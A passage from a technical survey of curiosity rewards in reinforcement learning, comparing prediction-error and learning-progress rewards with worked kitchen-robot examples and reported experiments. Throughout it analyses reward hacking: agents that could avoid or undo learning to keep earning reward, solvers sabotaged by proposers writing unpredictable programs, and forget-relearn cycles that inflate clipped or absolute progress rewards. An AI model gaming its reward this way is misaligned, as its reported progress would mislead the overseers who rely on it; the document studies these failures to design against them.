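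At first the agent mostly moved about, and the world model's training error fell as it learned the effects of the agent's movement. The error then rose because the agent had found the objects. It interacted with an object in about 60 per cent of frames, compared with 0.4 per cent for an agent that acted at random. In a room with two objects, agents with T = 40 later brought the objects together, and their training error rose once more. Agents with T = 5 did not bring the objects together.

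The curious agent's world model improved on separate test data collected by a random policy, although a designer who watched only the training error might have concluded that it was deteriorating. Haber and colleagues report that it identified the force applied to an object in 51.1 per cent of the difficult cases, compared with 42.1 per cent for a model trained on random behaviour. The torque scores were closer, at 43.2 and 41.3 per cent. The curious agent spent much less time simply moving about, but its model still scored 95.3 per cent on the easy test of forward movement, against 96.0 for the other model, so there was little sign of forgetting.

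This is good evidence that an agent can deliberately seek out its predictor's errors and thereby improve the predictor. It is weaker evidence that a curious agent won't interfere with its predictor's learning, because this agent had little opportunity to gain from interfering. Each update of the world model used two random examples from the latest 250 steps of each of 16 parallel simulations. Even with an update at every step, a given example would have only about a one in four chance of being used in training within the 40 steps that the self-model looked ahead. The totals that guided the agent would therefore reflect little of its actions' effect on the world model.

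The room also had no screen of white noise, but the agent could still make some errors that no learning would remove. For example, if it presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still whatever the force, so the agent cannot tell from the images how hard it pressed. Haber and colleagues warned that such an agent has a reason to fixate on these cases. In the second version they had it predict features instead, but they were unsure that this fully solved the problem.

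### Judging every plan by the present predictor

One proposed remedy changes how the agent evaluates its plans, so that no plan scores higher for spoiling the predictor. It comes from work on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that calculates its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse agents whose reward function can change while they act. They credit Schmidhuber with the idea of having such an agent judge all its simulated futures by its current reward function.

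For a curious agent, the world model is part of the reward function. At step k, an ordinary far-sighted agent values a plan at

e(s_k, a_k | θ_k) + γ e(s_{k+1}, a_{k+1} | θ_{k+1}) + γ² e(s_{k+2}, a_{k+2} | θ_{k+2}) + …

where each error comes from the world model as it will be by then. The remedy replaces every θ in this sum with θ_k, the present world model. An action can still lead to places that the present model predicts badly, but it cannot increase the total by changing the model.

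A fixed scorer works in the kitchen with the timetable. The ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 avoids the timetable because looking at it would end the reward from the boiler. The agent with a fixed scorer gets a reward of 1 per step from the boiler whether or not it looks, and 3 from looking at the timetable, so it looks and its actual world model learns.

One version of the remedy could make things worse. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that consider how a changed reward function will alter their own later choices from agents that ignore this. An agent that considers it may have a reason to preserve its present reward function, so that its later actions will still serve that function. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss curiosity, but for a curious agent, preserving the scorer would mean preventing the world model from learning. The safer kind of agent plans as if it would control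 all its later actions and judge them by its present model. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave this way, and that some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may not.

The result for the safer version assumes that the reward function does not affect the world directly and that the reward it assigns to a state does not depend on later versions of the function. A curious agent also cannot calculate a prediction's error before it knows the outcome, so it needs an estimate, such as the output of Haber and colleagues' self-model or the disagreement among several world models.

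Training in alternating phases is nearly the same remedy. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), one language model invents tasks and another tries to solve them. While the inventor learns, the system scores its tasks using the latest version of the solver, which stays fixed. The solver learns from the inventor's tasks in a separate phase.

Holding the scorer constant within a plan does not stop the real predictor from learning from whatever the agent collects. For example, an agent with the one-weight predictor might make a new plan at every step. After it visits A, the plan that scores best on the predictor's current errors is to go to B and stay there. Once the agent goes to B, training removes the error there but brings back the error at A, so the next plan is to go to A and stay there. The agent alternates forever, just as it would if it had planned to, although none of its plans involved making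 the predictor forget.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measured harm of this unplanned kind. Their scheduler chose training data for a model from 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and 8 sources of pure noise. It learned from past rewards which sources to prefer, and it did not plan. When the reward was prediction error, the scheduler chose noise 50.4 per cent of the time. After 5,000 steps, the model's accuracy on fixed test puzzles averaged 0.338 over 20 runs, compared with 0.376 when the scheduler chose uniformly at random. An ICM reward also left the model less accurate than random choice did, at 0.347. Time wasted on noise cannot explain this second loss, because the scheduler chose noise less often with the ICM reward than at random (17.9 per cent against 25).

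Scoring plans with the current predictor therefore rules out one kind of harm, in which the agent avoids learning something now so that it can keep earning reward for its errors later. Harm can still come from the agent pursuing whatever the predictor currently gets most wrong.

### The state of the direct evidence

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no agent that had learned to hinder its own predictor. Bhaskara and Wang's agents watched noise and Fernando and colleagues' agents provoked errors, but neither study showed an agent slowing its predictor's learning to gain later reward.

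*What You Think is What You See* (2026) trains agents built on models that process both images and text, and adds a reward for prediction error. The error vanished early in training, which the researchers call "curiosity drain". The agents had not found a way to sustain the reward, so the researchers added a "rejuvenation" procedure that sends the agent back to familiar states to look for finer detail.

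The nearest parallel is language models that set their own tasks. A proposer writes problems and a solver trains by attempting them, so the proposer controls the solver's training data much as a curious policy controls its predictor's. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a single network is both proposer and solver, and the proposer's objective is to minimise the solver's reward. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), designers commonly set the proposer's reward to one minus the solver's success rate, but only for tasks that the solver sometimes gets right. *CompassPlay* proposes basing the reward on where a task moves the solver instead.

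Proposers learn to exploit such rewards. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that a proposer rewarded for tasks of medium difficulty often writes ill-posed or unsolvable ones, which look difficult but provide no useful training. The system therefore rewards only tasks that pass a quality check.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a solver had to predict the output of short Python programs, and a proposer earned more the more often the solver failed. In some runs, a filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, the solver's accuracy rose from about 0.14 to around 0.7. Without it, accuracy fell below 0.01 in all four runs, including two in which the solver was rewarded only for correct answers. In those two, the proposer had filled the training data with programs whose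 output depended on things like random ordering or the display of decimals.

The algorithm gave the proposer no direct credit for weakening the solver, even though the proposer earned reward for the solver's failures and the solver ended up almost useless. The proposer's reward for a task depended on the current solver's eight attempts at that task and included nothing for failures on later tasks. Unpredictable programs earned reward immediately, as noise on a screen does for a curiosity-driven agent, and training on them damaged the solver.

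A second experiment by Pu and colleagues supports this reading. They repeated the runs in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The proposer still earned reward for the solver's failures, again with no filter. Solvers rewarded for correct answers now scored 0.50 and 0.58, close to their starting level of about 0.53, so they learned little but did not collapse. Two other solvers fell to 0.38 and 0.18. These were rewarded for agreeing with their own other answers, whether or not the answers were right, which is enough to explain the decline without any sabotage by the proposer.

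The kitchen with the timetable would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train short-sighted agents with γ = 0.5 and far-sighted ones with γ = 0.99, updating the world model after every step and giving each policy a memory of whether it had seen the timetable. They would then test every world model on the same sealed recordings of the boiler. If the incentive is revealed and the agents pursue it, only the far-sighted agents should learn to avoid the timetable, and their models should predict the boiler worse. In a control version, the boiler would switch on at random, so reading the timetable would no longer reduce later rewards and the far-sighted agents should read it too.

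## Rewarding the fall in error

A far-sighted agent avoids the timetable because a prediction-error reward stops once the model has learned. In November 1991 Schmidhuber proposed paying for the learning instead. In the notation used earlier, the simplest version of this reward is

r_t = e(s_t, a_t | θ_t) − e(s_t, a_t | θ_{t+1})

where θ_{t+1} is the world model after it has trained on the latest observation. Both errors concern the same transition, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the action. The kitchen robot predicts what the push will do, sees the result, trains on it, predicts the same push again and earns the difference between the two errors. This is learning progress over a single update.

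Supporters of rewarding the fall in error claim that it removes both faults of the error reward. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) write in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that an observation containing only noise earns nothing, because it does not improve the model's predictions. A model that fails to learn also earns nothing, however wrong it is.

### The kitchen under the new reward

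The table below adds the progress reward to the earlier example, in which the kitchen's error starts at 8 and halves with each visit, and the screen's error is always 1.

| What the robot does | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress | Kitchen error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the screen for all ten steps | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Looks around the kitchen for all ten steps | about 16 | 7.99 | less than 0.01 |
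| Visits the kitchen four times, then watches the screen | 21 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Stays in a kitchen whose error never falls | 80 | 0 | 8 |

The kitchen now gives a reward of 4, then 2, then 1, and so on. Each visit starts from the error at which the last one ended, so the total reward is 8 minus the remaining error and cannot exceed 8. The best policy is to spend all ten steps in the kitchen, which also produces the best model. Slower learning no longer raises the total reward. If the predictor lost only a quarter of its error at each visit, the best total would drop from 7.99 to 7.55, whereas under the error reward it rose from 21 to about 31.

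Rewarding the fall in error also solves the timetable problem. The robot earns 3 points for reading the timetable and nothing for watching the unpredictable boiler, so it should read the timetable whatever its discount factor.

The limit of 8 holds because only the robot's visits change the kitchen error. If something else raised the error again between visits, the robot could earn the same points again. A new source of noise can also give a little reward at first, while the model learns the noise's average. Mittal and Gupta proved that the total reward an agent can earn is finite when the reward is the signed fall in a fixed average loss.

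### Schmidhuber's four networks

The one-step formula simplifies the system Schmidhuber built in 1991. His paper named two ways to waste training time: exploring what the model already predicts well, and exploring what it is unlikely ever to predict better. To avoid the second, the system estimated how reliable its predictions were and used the change in that estimate as the reward.

The system had four networks. M was the world model. C, the confidence network, learned how large M's error tended to be for a given input. A chose the actions, and Q estimated the long-run reward of each action in each state. One step went as follows:

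1. A chose an action, although the system sometimes replaced it with a random one.
2. M predicted the result, the agent acted, and M trained on what happened.
3. C trained on the size of M's error.
4. The system subtracted C's new estimate for this situation from its old one and paid out the difference, together with any outside reward.
5. Q moved towards this payment plus the discounted value of the next state, and A trained to choose the action with the highest Q.

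If C estimated an error of 5 for the cupboard door before the push and 4.8 after it, the reward was 0.2. If the estimate rose, the reward was negative. In this original version, the goal was to maximize the discounted sum of all these rewards, "positive or negative".

The estimate also averages out lucky and unlucky guesses. In front of a noisy screen, it rises after a bad guess and falls after a good one, and once it has settled these changes roughly cancel. But if C's first estimate of M's error on the screen is too high, the agent earns reward as C corrects it, even though M has learned nothing.

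Schmidhuber tested the system in a grid-like world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. He measured M's squared error only on the deterministic reactions. In the best case, the error fell ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent concentrated on states where M could still improve. The paper leaves the details to a technical report.

The same paper sketches a variant in which another network predicts how training will change M's output, and the reward is the size of the predicted change. Noise pushes M's output one way and then the other, so the predicted change approaches zero. Unlike the one-step formula, both designs average over many observations before giving a reward.

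### From prediction to compression

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the agent stores everything it has ever observed and done, and a program called the compressor looks for regularities that let it encode this history in fewer bits. A good predictor can serve as a compressor, since the agent then needs to record only the cases that it predicts wrongly. The curiosity reward is the number of bits saved:

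r = L(p_old, h) − L(p_new, h)

where h is the history so far, p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after an improvement, and L is the length of the encoded history. Schmidhuber's example is the law of gravity, a short formula that greatly shortens the record of every apple anyone has seen fall. He calls a large saving of this kind a discovery.

A dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring on this account, because the room's record is already as short as it can be and the screen's will never get shorter. What counts as noise depends on the compressor. The digits of π look random to a learner that only studies which digits tend to follow which, but a short program generates all of them. A learner able to find that program could make enormous progress where the first would make none.

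Schmidhuber insists that the old and new compressors be compared on the same data, the agent's whole history. If an update improves the latest prediction but worsens a hundred older ones, the history takes more bits to encode and the reward is negative, whereas the one-step formula would give a positive reward for the same update. Comparing on the whole history takes more computing time because the agent has to re-encode everything it has seen. Schmidhuber suggested letting the compressor run separately and giving the reward whenever it finishes, but then the policy's learning algorithm must work out which of many past actions led to the reward. He left open when an agent could measure progress accurately with little computation.

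To measure what an observation has taught the agent without training runs, Elmoznino and colleagues tried in-context learners as world models. These are pretrained sequence models whose predictions improve as their input grows longer, with no change to their weights. But measuring learning progress requires scoring the model's prediction of a transition again after the model has seen that transition. The researchers show that, in general environments, an in-context learner's prediction errors cannot provide this second score.

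Their substitute hides one observation from the model and measures how much worse it then predicts the rest of the episode. This measure has its own bias, because it can reward an observation from which the model learns nothing about how its world works. For example, seeing where a ball is now helps a model predict where it will be a moment later, even if the model has already learned the laws of motion.

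### Interestingness as a forecast

All these rewards arrive after the agent has learned, but it has to choose where to go beforehand. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it keeps working on something. Schmidhuber's 1991 system already learned such a forecast in its Q-values. The new paper examines when past progress helps predict future progress.

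The argument follows the length of the shortest known description of some data as the search for a better one continues. The length stays flat for a while, drops when the search finds a regularity, and then stays flat again. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the time since the last drop the stagnation length. Write it as g. Under two standard assumptions about which data are likely to occur, the probability of another drop is roughly

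2^(−g)

with a correction that depends on the length of the data. Each further unit of stagnation therefore about halves the chance of another discovery. The number and size of the earlier drops hardly matter, which goes against methods that send a learner wherever its latest improvement was largest.

Expected progress depends on what we assume about the source of the data. For the same history, it is much larger if the data come from random programs than if they come from random strings of bits. It is close to zero under a third assumption, which makes data from slow programs unlikely.

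The result is hard to apply directly because g counts bits of complexity, not training steps. Converting g to running time involves the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a halting program of a given length can run and grows faster than any computable function. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer showed the same trends over feasible running times. This supports the rule of thumb that an agent should stay with whatever has most recently yielded progress.

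Learning the forecast from experience is also difficult because the forecast changes as the agent learns, and measuring each true value may take a whole training run. When a model trains on large batches, it is also unclear which observation caused the improvement. A progress reward can therefore guide a policy badly even when the reward is correct.

### Subtracting a learned noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang object to the one-step formula because it scores only the latest transition. Like Schmidhuber in 2008, they want to count the effect of each update on everything the agent has seen. They start from

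r_t = Σ_{t'≤t} [ e(s_{t'}, a_{t'} | θ_t) − e(s_{t'}, a_{t'} | θ_{t+1}) ]

which adds up the fall in error over every transition up to step t. Computing this at every step would take time proportional to the square of the number of steps.

The sum becomes simpler when rewards are not discounted. Consider a transition that the agent visits at step 5. Its error enters the payment for step 5 and for every step after that, once as the error before an update and once as the error after it. The "after" of each step is the "before" of the next, so they cancel. All that remains is the error at step 5 minus the error at the end of training. The reward for the whole run is therefore

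Σ_t [ e(s_t, a_t | θ_t) − e(s_t, a_t | θ_{T+1}) ]

where T is the last step. The agent cannot know the final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the average error of a fully trained model, which is ideally the noise floor. Their method, Curiosity-Critic, estimates this floor with a second network, the critic:

1. The world model makes its prediction, and the system measures the error.
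2. The world model trains on the observation.
3. The system measures the error again on the same observation.
4. The critic trains to predict this second error from the state and the action.
5. The reward is the first error minus the critic's estimate.
6. The policy learns from the reward.

The critic has an easier task than the world model because it predicts only the size of the error, not what the agent will see. It can also recover from mistakes. If it underestimates the error in a noisy place, the reward there stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic the data it needs to raise its estimate.

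Although the derivation starts from progress, the final reward is the amount of error above a floor. With an exact floor of zero, ten visits to the kitchen would earn nearly 16 points, as under the raw error reward, rather than 8. If the model lost only a quarter of its error per visit, they would earn about 30, so the agent again earns more by learning slowly, at least where there is no noise.

A learned critic weakens this effect. If updates kept leaving the kitchen error at 8, the critic's estimate would rise towards 8 and the reward would shrink. If the critic's estimate always equalled the latest error after training, the method would become the one-step progress reward. Curiosity-Critic lies between rewarding reducible error and rewarding its removal, depending on how quickly the critic learns.

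### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang compared these rewards in a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 450 cells on the left shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Neighbouring patterns are shifted copies of each other, so what the model learns in one cell can help it in the next. The cells on the right show a new random pattern at every visit. The world model receives the row and column of the agent's cell and predicts the pattern. On the right, its best prediction is grey everywhere, which leaves an error of about 7.07.

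The agent started on the random side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps, and the world model trained once per step. The policy kept a running average of the reward from each cell. Seven times out of ten, the agent moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest average, and otherwise it moved at random. The researchers measured the model's average error over all 450 learnable cells, including any the agent had not visited. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds. Random Network Distillation (RND), one of the rival methods, rewards the error of a network that learns to copy a fixed random network. This error measures how unfamiliar an input is.

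| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Share of late steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise floor | 1.736 | 95.3% |

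With the raw error reward, the model did no better on the learnable cells than an untrained one. Curiosity-Critic came close to the version that knew the true noise floor, and its critic was within 5 per cent of the true value for the random cells after 400 steps. Curiosity-Critic brought the model's error below 3 by step 13,400, while RND took until step 21,700.

Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the differences in error. The agent rewarded for rarely visited cells spent more time there than the random agent, yet its model had more than twice the error. A version of Curiosity-Critic that kept a separate estimate for each cell spent only 32.0 per cent of its late steps there, about as many as one-step progress did, and still reached an error of 1.912. The error must also depend on which learnable cells the agent visits and in what order.

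### Why one-step progress did worse than moving at random

Random movement is a strong baseline in this grid because there are no walls and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell, so an agent soon drifts into it. In a maze, random movement would do much worse. Still, a reward designed to ignore noise should have done better than no reward, but one-step progress produced a worse model than random movement in four of the five runs.

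Bhaskara and Wang attribute the agent's wandering to the variability of its reward. One update can cut the error sharply in any cell, random or not, so the agent's average rewards did not reliably indicate which cells to visit. Early in training, it spent only 14.6 per cent of its steps in the learnable half.

The formula also has a flaw that averaging cannot cure. It measures the second error on the very observation the model has just trained on. Suppose a pixel is white (1) or black (0) at random, and each update moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards what the screen showed:

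- The model predicts 0.5 and the pixel is white. The update moves the prediction to 0.6, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the agent earns 0.1.
- The next pixel is black. The error is now 0.6, the update cuts it to 0.48, and the agent earns 0.12.

The agent earns an average of 0.1 per visit for as long as it watches, while the prediction fluctuates around 0.5 and the model learns nothing. If the system measured both errors on a fresh observation of the same pixel, each would average 0.5, so the average reward would be zero.

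The claim that noise earns no reward in the long run therefore holds only if the updates shrink towards zero or the system measures progress on something other than the observation it has just used. Bhaskara and Wang argue that an update on pure noise leaves the expected error unchanged, which is true for fresh observations but not for the observation just used for the update. They also clipped negative rewards to zero, so an update that made the latest prediction worse brought no penalty. The experiment did not separate these effects from simple variability.

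It also did not test Schmidhuber's 1991 system, which rewarded changes in a slowly learned estimate of error and kept the negative rewards.

### Predicting the old model's error

Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou, An and Du (2025) introduced in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoids scoring the model on an observation it has just trained on. Its world model trains only once every N steps, and a second network, the error model, learns how wrong the previous version of the world model tended to be. The method works like this:

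1. The current world model predicts the next observation, and the system takes the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. The system stores the transition for the world model's next training and the log error for the error model's.
3. The error model estimates the log error that the previous world model would have had in the same situation.
4. The reward is this estimate minus the current log error. It is zero until the system has stored enough errors to train on.
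5. The policy learns from this reward plus any outside reward.
6. After N steps, both networks train on what the system has stored.

The current model is scored on an observation it has not yet trained on. On a noisy screen, the old and new models have the same average error, so the rewards average to zero. A simpler design would keep a copy of the old world model and run it on the same observation. Hou and colleagues use a learned average instead because it fits their theorem linking the reward to information gain.

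The logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportional fall in error. A fall in mean squared error from 8 to 4 gives a reward of about 0.69, and so does a fall from 0.08 to 0.04. If every round of training halved the error in a kitchen without noise, the agent could keep receiving 0.69 per round indefinitely. Its total reward would no longer be limited to 8, and most of it would come from improvements too small to matter. Noise in the observations restores a limit because it stops the error from approaching zero.

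### Where Learning Progress Monitoring won and lost

Hou and colleagues first tested the reward itself on images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. AMA, a rival method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the squared error, needed about 400 steps and for a while gave higher rewards for the random digits.

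The second test was a maze of three rooms and 2,176 places, which the agent saw as colour images. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood still. Over ten runs, agents with the new reward visited an average of 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any rival method.

In the paper's own figures, the best result in the maze without noise is 1,276, from EDT, a method that rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode, although the text credits Learning Progress Monitoring. The average reported for Learning Progress Monitoring across the three versions is 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 without noise. Its agents therefore covered more ground with noise than without it, so something besides resistance to noise must have affected these counts.

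The third test used MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| Method | Bins reached without noise | Bins reached with noise |
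|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among an ensemble of models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Prediction error in ICM-style features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring scored nearly 15 percentage points below the ensemble and also trailed three other methods. With noise, it led by 6 points. That lead is uncertain because there were only five runs and the method's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The evidence that noise hurts it less is stronger. Its coverage fell by about an eighth, while the ensemble's fell by a third and the ICM-style reward lost most of its coverage.

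On Atari video games, with outside reward for points, the method scored highest in four of six comparisons. The noise was again a random photograph, shown whenever the agent chose to do nothing. With the noise added, the method's scores fell by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. A different method had scored highest in Space Invaders without the noise, but it lost its entire score when the noise was added.

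In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that many curious agents never score, the method earned points within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many. The intrinsic reward faded until around 20 million steps, when the agent entered an unfamiliar area and the reward rose sharply. In a small grid world with deadly lava, the method did about as well as ICM.

### Learning that the error does not show

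A progress reward can miss learning even where there is no noise, because a model can learn for some time before its error falls. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, point out that training sometimes stalls and then improves abruptly, and that a temporary rise in error can precede better performance. A reward based on the change in error would be zero during the stall and negative during the rise. If the kitchen robot needed ten visits before its error fell, it would get no reward for the first nine and might leave too early.

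They propose to look at the model's weights instead. Their reward is high if an observation would change weights that recent training has been moving steadily in one direction. Noise pushes the weights in inconsistent directions, so the changes it causes largely cancel. In an image-labelling test with tasks of different difficulty, a learner guided by this signal visited the tasks whose error was falling fastest, but it did not learn faster overall than one that chose tasks at random. In four navigation puzzles, unpredictable observations had reduced ICM's exploration, and replacing its prediction error with the new signal restored it.

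Blad and colleagues count weight changes that oppose the current direction of training as well as changes that reinforce it, and they accept that steady movement in the weights does not guarantee better performance. Their measure therefore loses part of what made progress attractive as a reward, since the one-step formula at least requires the error to fall somewhere.

### What the tests put under pressure

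The experiments with Curiosity-Critic and Learning Progress Monitoring measure how well agents resist noise that the researchers placed in the environment. In the grid, an agent could waste time on random cells, but it could not make a learnable pattern random. Its policy also looked only one cell ahead, so it could not have learned to give up reward now for the sake of later errors.

Hou and colleagues' agents learned from discounted future rewards, but none of the tests measured the accuracy of the world model. The maze and MountainCar tests counted the places or bins the agent visited, and the Atari tests counted points, so a policy that covered a lot of ground while hindering its own predictor would have scored just as well.

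## How a progress reward can be earned without lasting learning

An agent rewarded for reducing its predictor's error gains nothing if the predictor stays wrong, but it may gain if the predictor repeatedly gets worse and recovers, because error falls during each recovery. Whether it gains depends on how the system treats rises in error and which data it uses to measure the change.

### Forgetting and relearning

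A designer can handle a rise in error in at least three ways. Signed progress subtracts the rise from the reward, clipped progress ignores it, and absolute progress adds it, treating any change in error as a sign of learning.

Suppose the kitchen robot cuts its error in the kitchen from 8 to 1. It then trains in the garage, where interference pushes the kitchen error back up to 5, and returns to the kitchen until the error is 1 again. The system keeps checking the kitchen error even while the robot is in the garage.

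| What happens to the kitchen error | Signed | Clipped | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learning, 8 to 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Forgetting, 1 to 5 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Relearning, 5 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| First learning, then ten cycles of forgetting and relearning | 7 | 47 | 87 |

The robot knows no more about the kitchen after the tenth cycle than it did before the first. Only the signed total reflects that.

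Mittal and Gupta prove that if a model alternates between a better and a worse state, the clipped reward grows in proportion to the number of cycles while the net improvement is zero. They also ran such a cycle on their grid-puzzle model. Over 20 runs, the clipped reward averaged 1.417 and signed progress averaged −0.072, so on average the model ended slightly worse than it began. Clipped reward exceeded signed progress in every run. They moved the model between states themselves, so the test shows what a cycle would earn but not whether an agent would discover one.

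An agent would need little effort to forget what it had learned. Sanati and colleagues cite earlier work that found forgetting even when the task never changes and the data keep coming from the same source. Relearning also seems dependable. Speckmann and Eimer's agent repeatedly lost and regained a navigation skill, and in their ten runs it never lost the ability to relearn. Its success rate swung between about 80 and 10 per cent, so a clipped reward that counted only gains in success would have given it about 0.7 per cycle. The first learning and one relearning would bring the total to about 1.5, although the net rise in a success rate can never exceed 1.

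Relearning may not matter early in training, when a robot can earn 7 in each new room and only 4 by relearning the kitchen. Once no new rooms are left, relearning is the only source of reward, so a short experiment could miss the problem. The robot also needs little foresight to behave this way. If it goes wherever it expects the largest fall in error, it will return to the kitchen once it has forgotten enough.

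Clipping also lets the agent earn reward from noise. Suppose a dial shows 0 half the time and otherwise +2 or −2 at random. The best prediction is 0, which is off by either 0 or 2, so the average error, or noise floor, is 1. Error minus the floor is then −1 or +1, which averages zero. Clipping turns the −1 into 0, so the agent earns half a point per step on average, forever.

Bhaskara and Wang clip their rewards in this way. They argue that the expected error cannot be below the noise floor, so a negative reward must be a temporary artefact of a noisy or early estimate. They are right about the expected error, but clipping removes only the negative artefacts and leaves the positive ones. Their grid world could hardly show this problem, because a grey prediction is off by exactly half on each of the 200 random pixels, so the error on them is the same for every pattern.

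### Practising what the agent has lost

There is a good reason to pay attention to falling competence, which is that the agent may need to practise. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, built this into a simulated robot arm facing two cubes. The arm learned four kinds of task: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. It spent a tenth of its episodes testing itself. For each task, the system took the success rate over recent tests and subtracted the rate over the same number of tests before those. This difference is the task's learning progress, LP. The probability of choosing task i was

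p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP_i| / Σ_j |LP_j|

where N is the number of tasks, the upright bars remove the minus sign from any decline, and ε is the share of choices that the system makes at random. The same probabilities decided which tasks the arm trained on from stored experience.

For example, suppose ε is 0.2 and one of the four tasks has improved by 0.1, another has declined by 0.3, and the other two have not changed. The declining task gets 65 per cent of the choices and the improving one gets 25 per cent. If the system treated the decline as zero, the improving task would get 85 per cent and the declining one 5 per cent.

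In one run, the arm lost some of its skill at placing a cube after about 80,000 episodes, apparently because it had been training on other tasks. This raised its absolute progress on the cube task, so the system directed more practice to it. Colas and colleagues could not trigger such forgetting at will, so they tested recovery with a sensor fault that shifted the perceived position of one cube. Agents that used absolute progress regained 95 per cent of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose tasks at random.

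The policy that moved the arm had little incentive to forget, because absolute progress only determined which tasks it practised. Its reward was −1 when the arm missed its current goal and 0 when the arm reached it. A fixed formula chose the tasks, rather than a learning algorithm trained to increase future progress.

Absolute progress becomes a problem if it is used as a policy's reward, because the agent is then rewarded immediately for every loss of skill. The cycle between 80 and 10 per cent success would earn 1.4 each time, half of it for getting worse. A clipped reward would give the agent zero for the forgetting itself.

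Absolute values also make luck look like progress. Suppose the task is to guess a coin toss and each success rate comes from ten tests. The true success rate never changes, but the measured rates from two sets of tests will differ by 18 percentage points on average. The task would look about as interesting as one in which the agent was really improving by that much between sets. If the differences kept their signs, they would average zero. The CURIOUS experiments did not test for this, because their distracting tasks involved cubes that the arm couldn't reach.

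### Scoring only where the agent is

Keeping the negative rewards helps only if the system measures the forgetting. One-step progress is measured only on the transition the agent has just visited, so it misses forgetting elsewhere.

In the one-weight example, where the agent alternates between situations A and B, training at B cuts the error there from 2 to 0, so the agent earns 2. The same update raises the error at A from 0 to 2, but the reward doesn't include that increase. The agent then goes to A and earns 2 again. Signed one-step progress therefore gives 2 per step forever, as the prediction-error reward did. If the system scored every update on both situations, the two changes would cancel and the agent would earn nothing.

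Even when the predictor eventually learns both situations, this reward overstates how much it has learned. In the version with two input vectors, each visit removes the whole error at that situation, so one-step progress again gives the same reward as prediction error. The errors at A and B each fall from 1 to 0, a total of 2, but at an input similarity of 0.9 the agent earns 20. The extra reward comes from repeatedly correcting errors at one situation that visits to the other partly restore.

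Mittal and Gupta compared the two ways of scoring progress on their grid puzzles. Total progress was between 29.0 and 30.0 when scored on the stream of data the model was training on, and between 0.72 and 0.74 when scored on fixed puzzles it never trained on. These figures come from two settings of a parameter that biased the stream. At a stronger setting, the model became slightly worse on the fixed puzzles.

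Some of the 40-fold gap may come from different units, so it doesn't mean that the model forgot and relearned everything 40 times. Suppose a model learns 24 unrelated families of puzzles one after another and reduces its loss on each by 1. If the system scores each step only on the family in use, the total reduction is 24, while the average loss over all the families falls by 1. The gap was just as large at the setting with the least bias, which fits this explanation. Still, the experiment shows that a large total on the agent's own stream is weak evidence of improvement elsewhere.

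A policy can also earn stream progress by learning things that don't matter. Mittal and Gupta's proof uses a predictor with two parts, one that affects only the stream score and another that affects only the fixed test score. The stream score can therefore improve at every step while the test score gets worse. For example, a robot might memorise one wallpaper pattern after another while its predictions about the kitchen get worse.

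The more elaborate method of Hou and colleagues has a similar gap, although they do not discuss it. Their reward compares the current model's error with an estimate of the previous version's error in the same place. Suppose the model forgets the kitchen while the robot is away, and the robot stays away through one more update. When it returns, the current and previous versions predict the kitchen equally badly, so an accurate estimate produces a reward of about zero. After the next update, the model has relearned the kitchen, and the robot is rewarded for the improvement. It received no penalty for the forgetting because the system never compared the versions from before and after it in the kitchen. The method trains its world model on stored transitions, which should make such forgetting less common.

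### Errors that never quite reach zero

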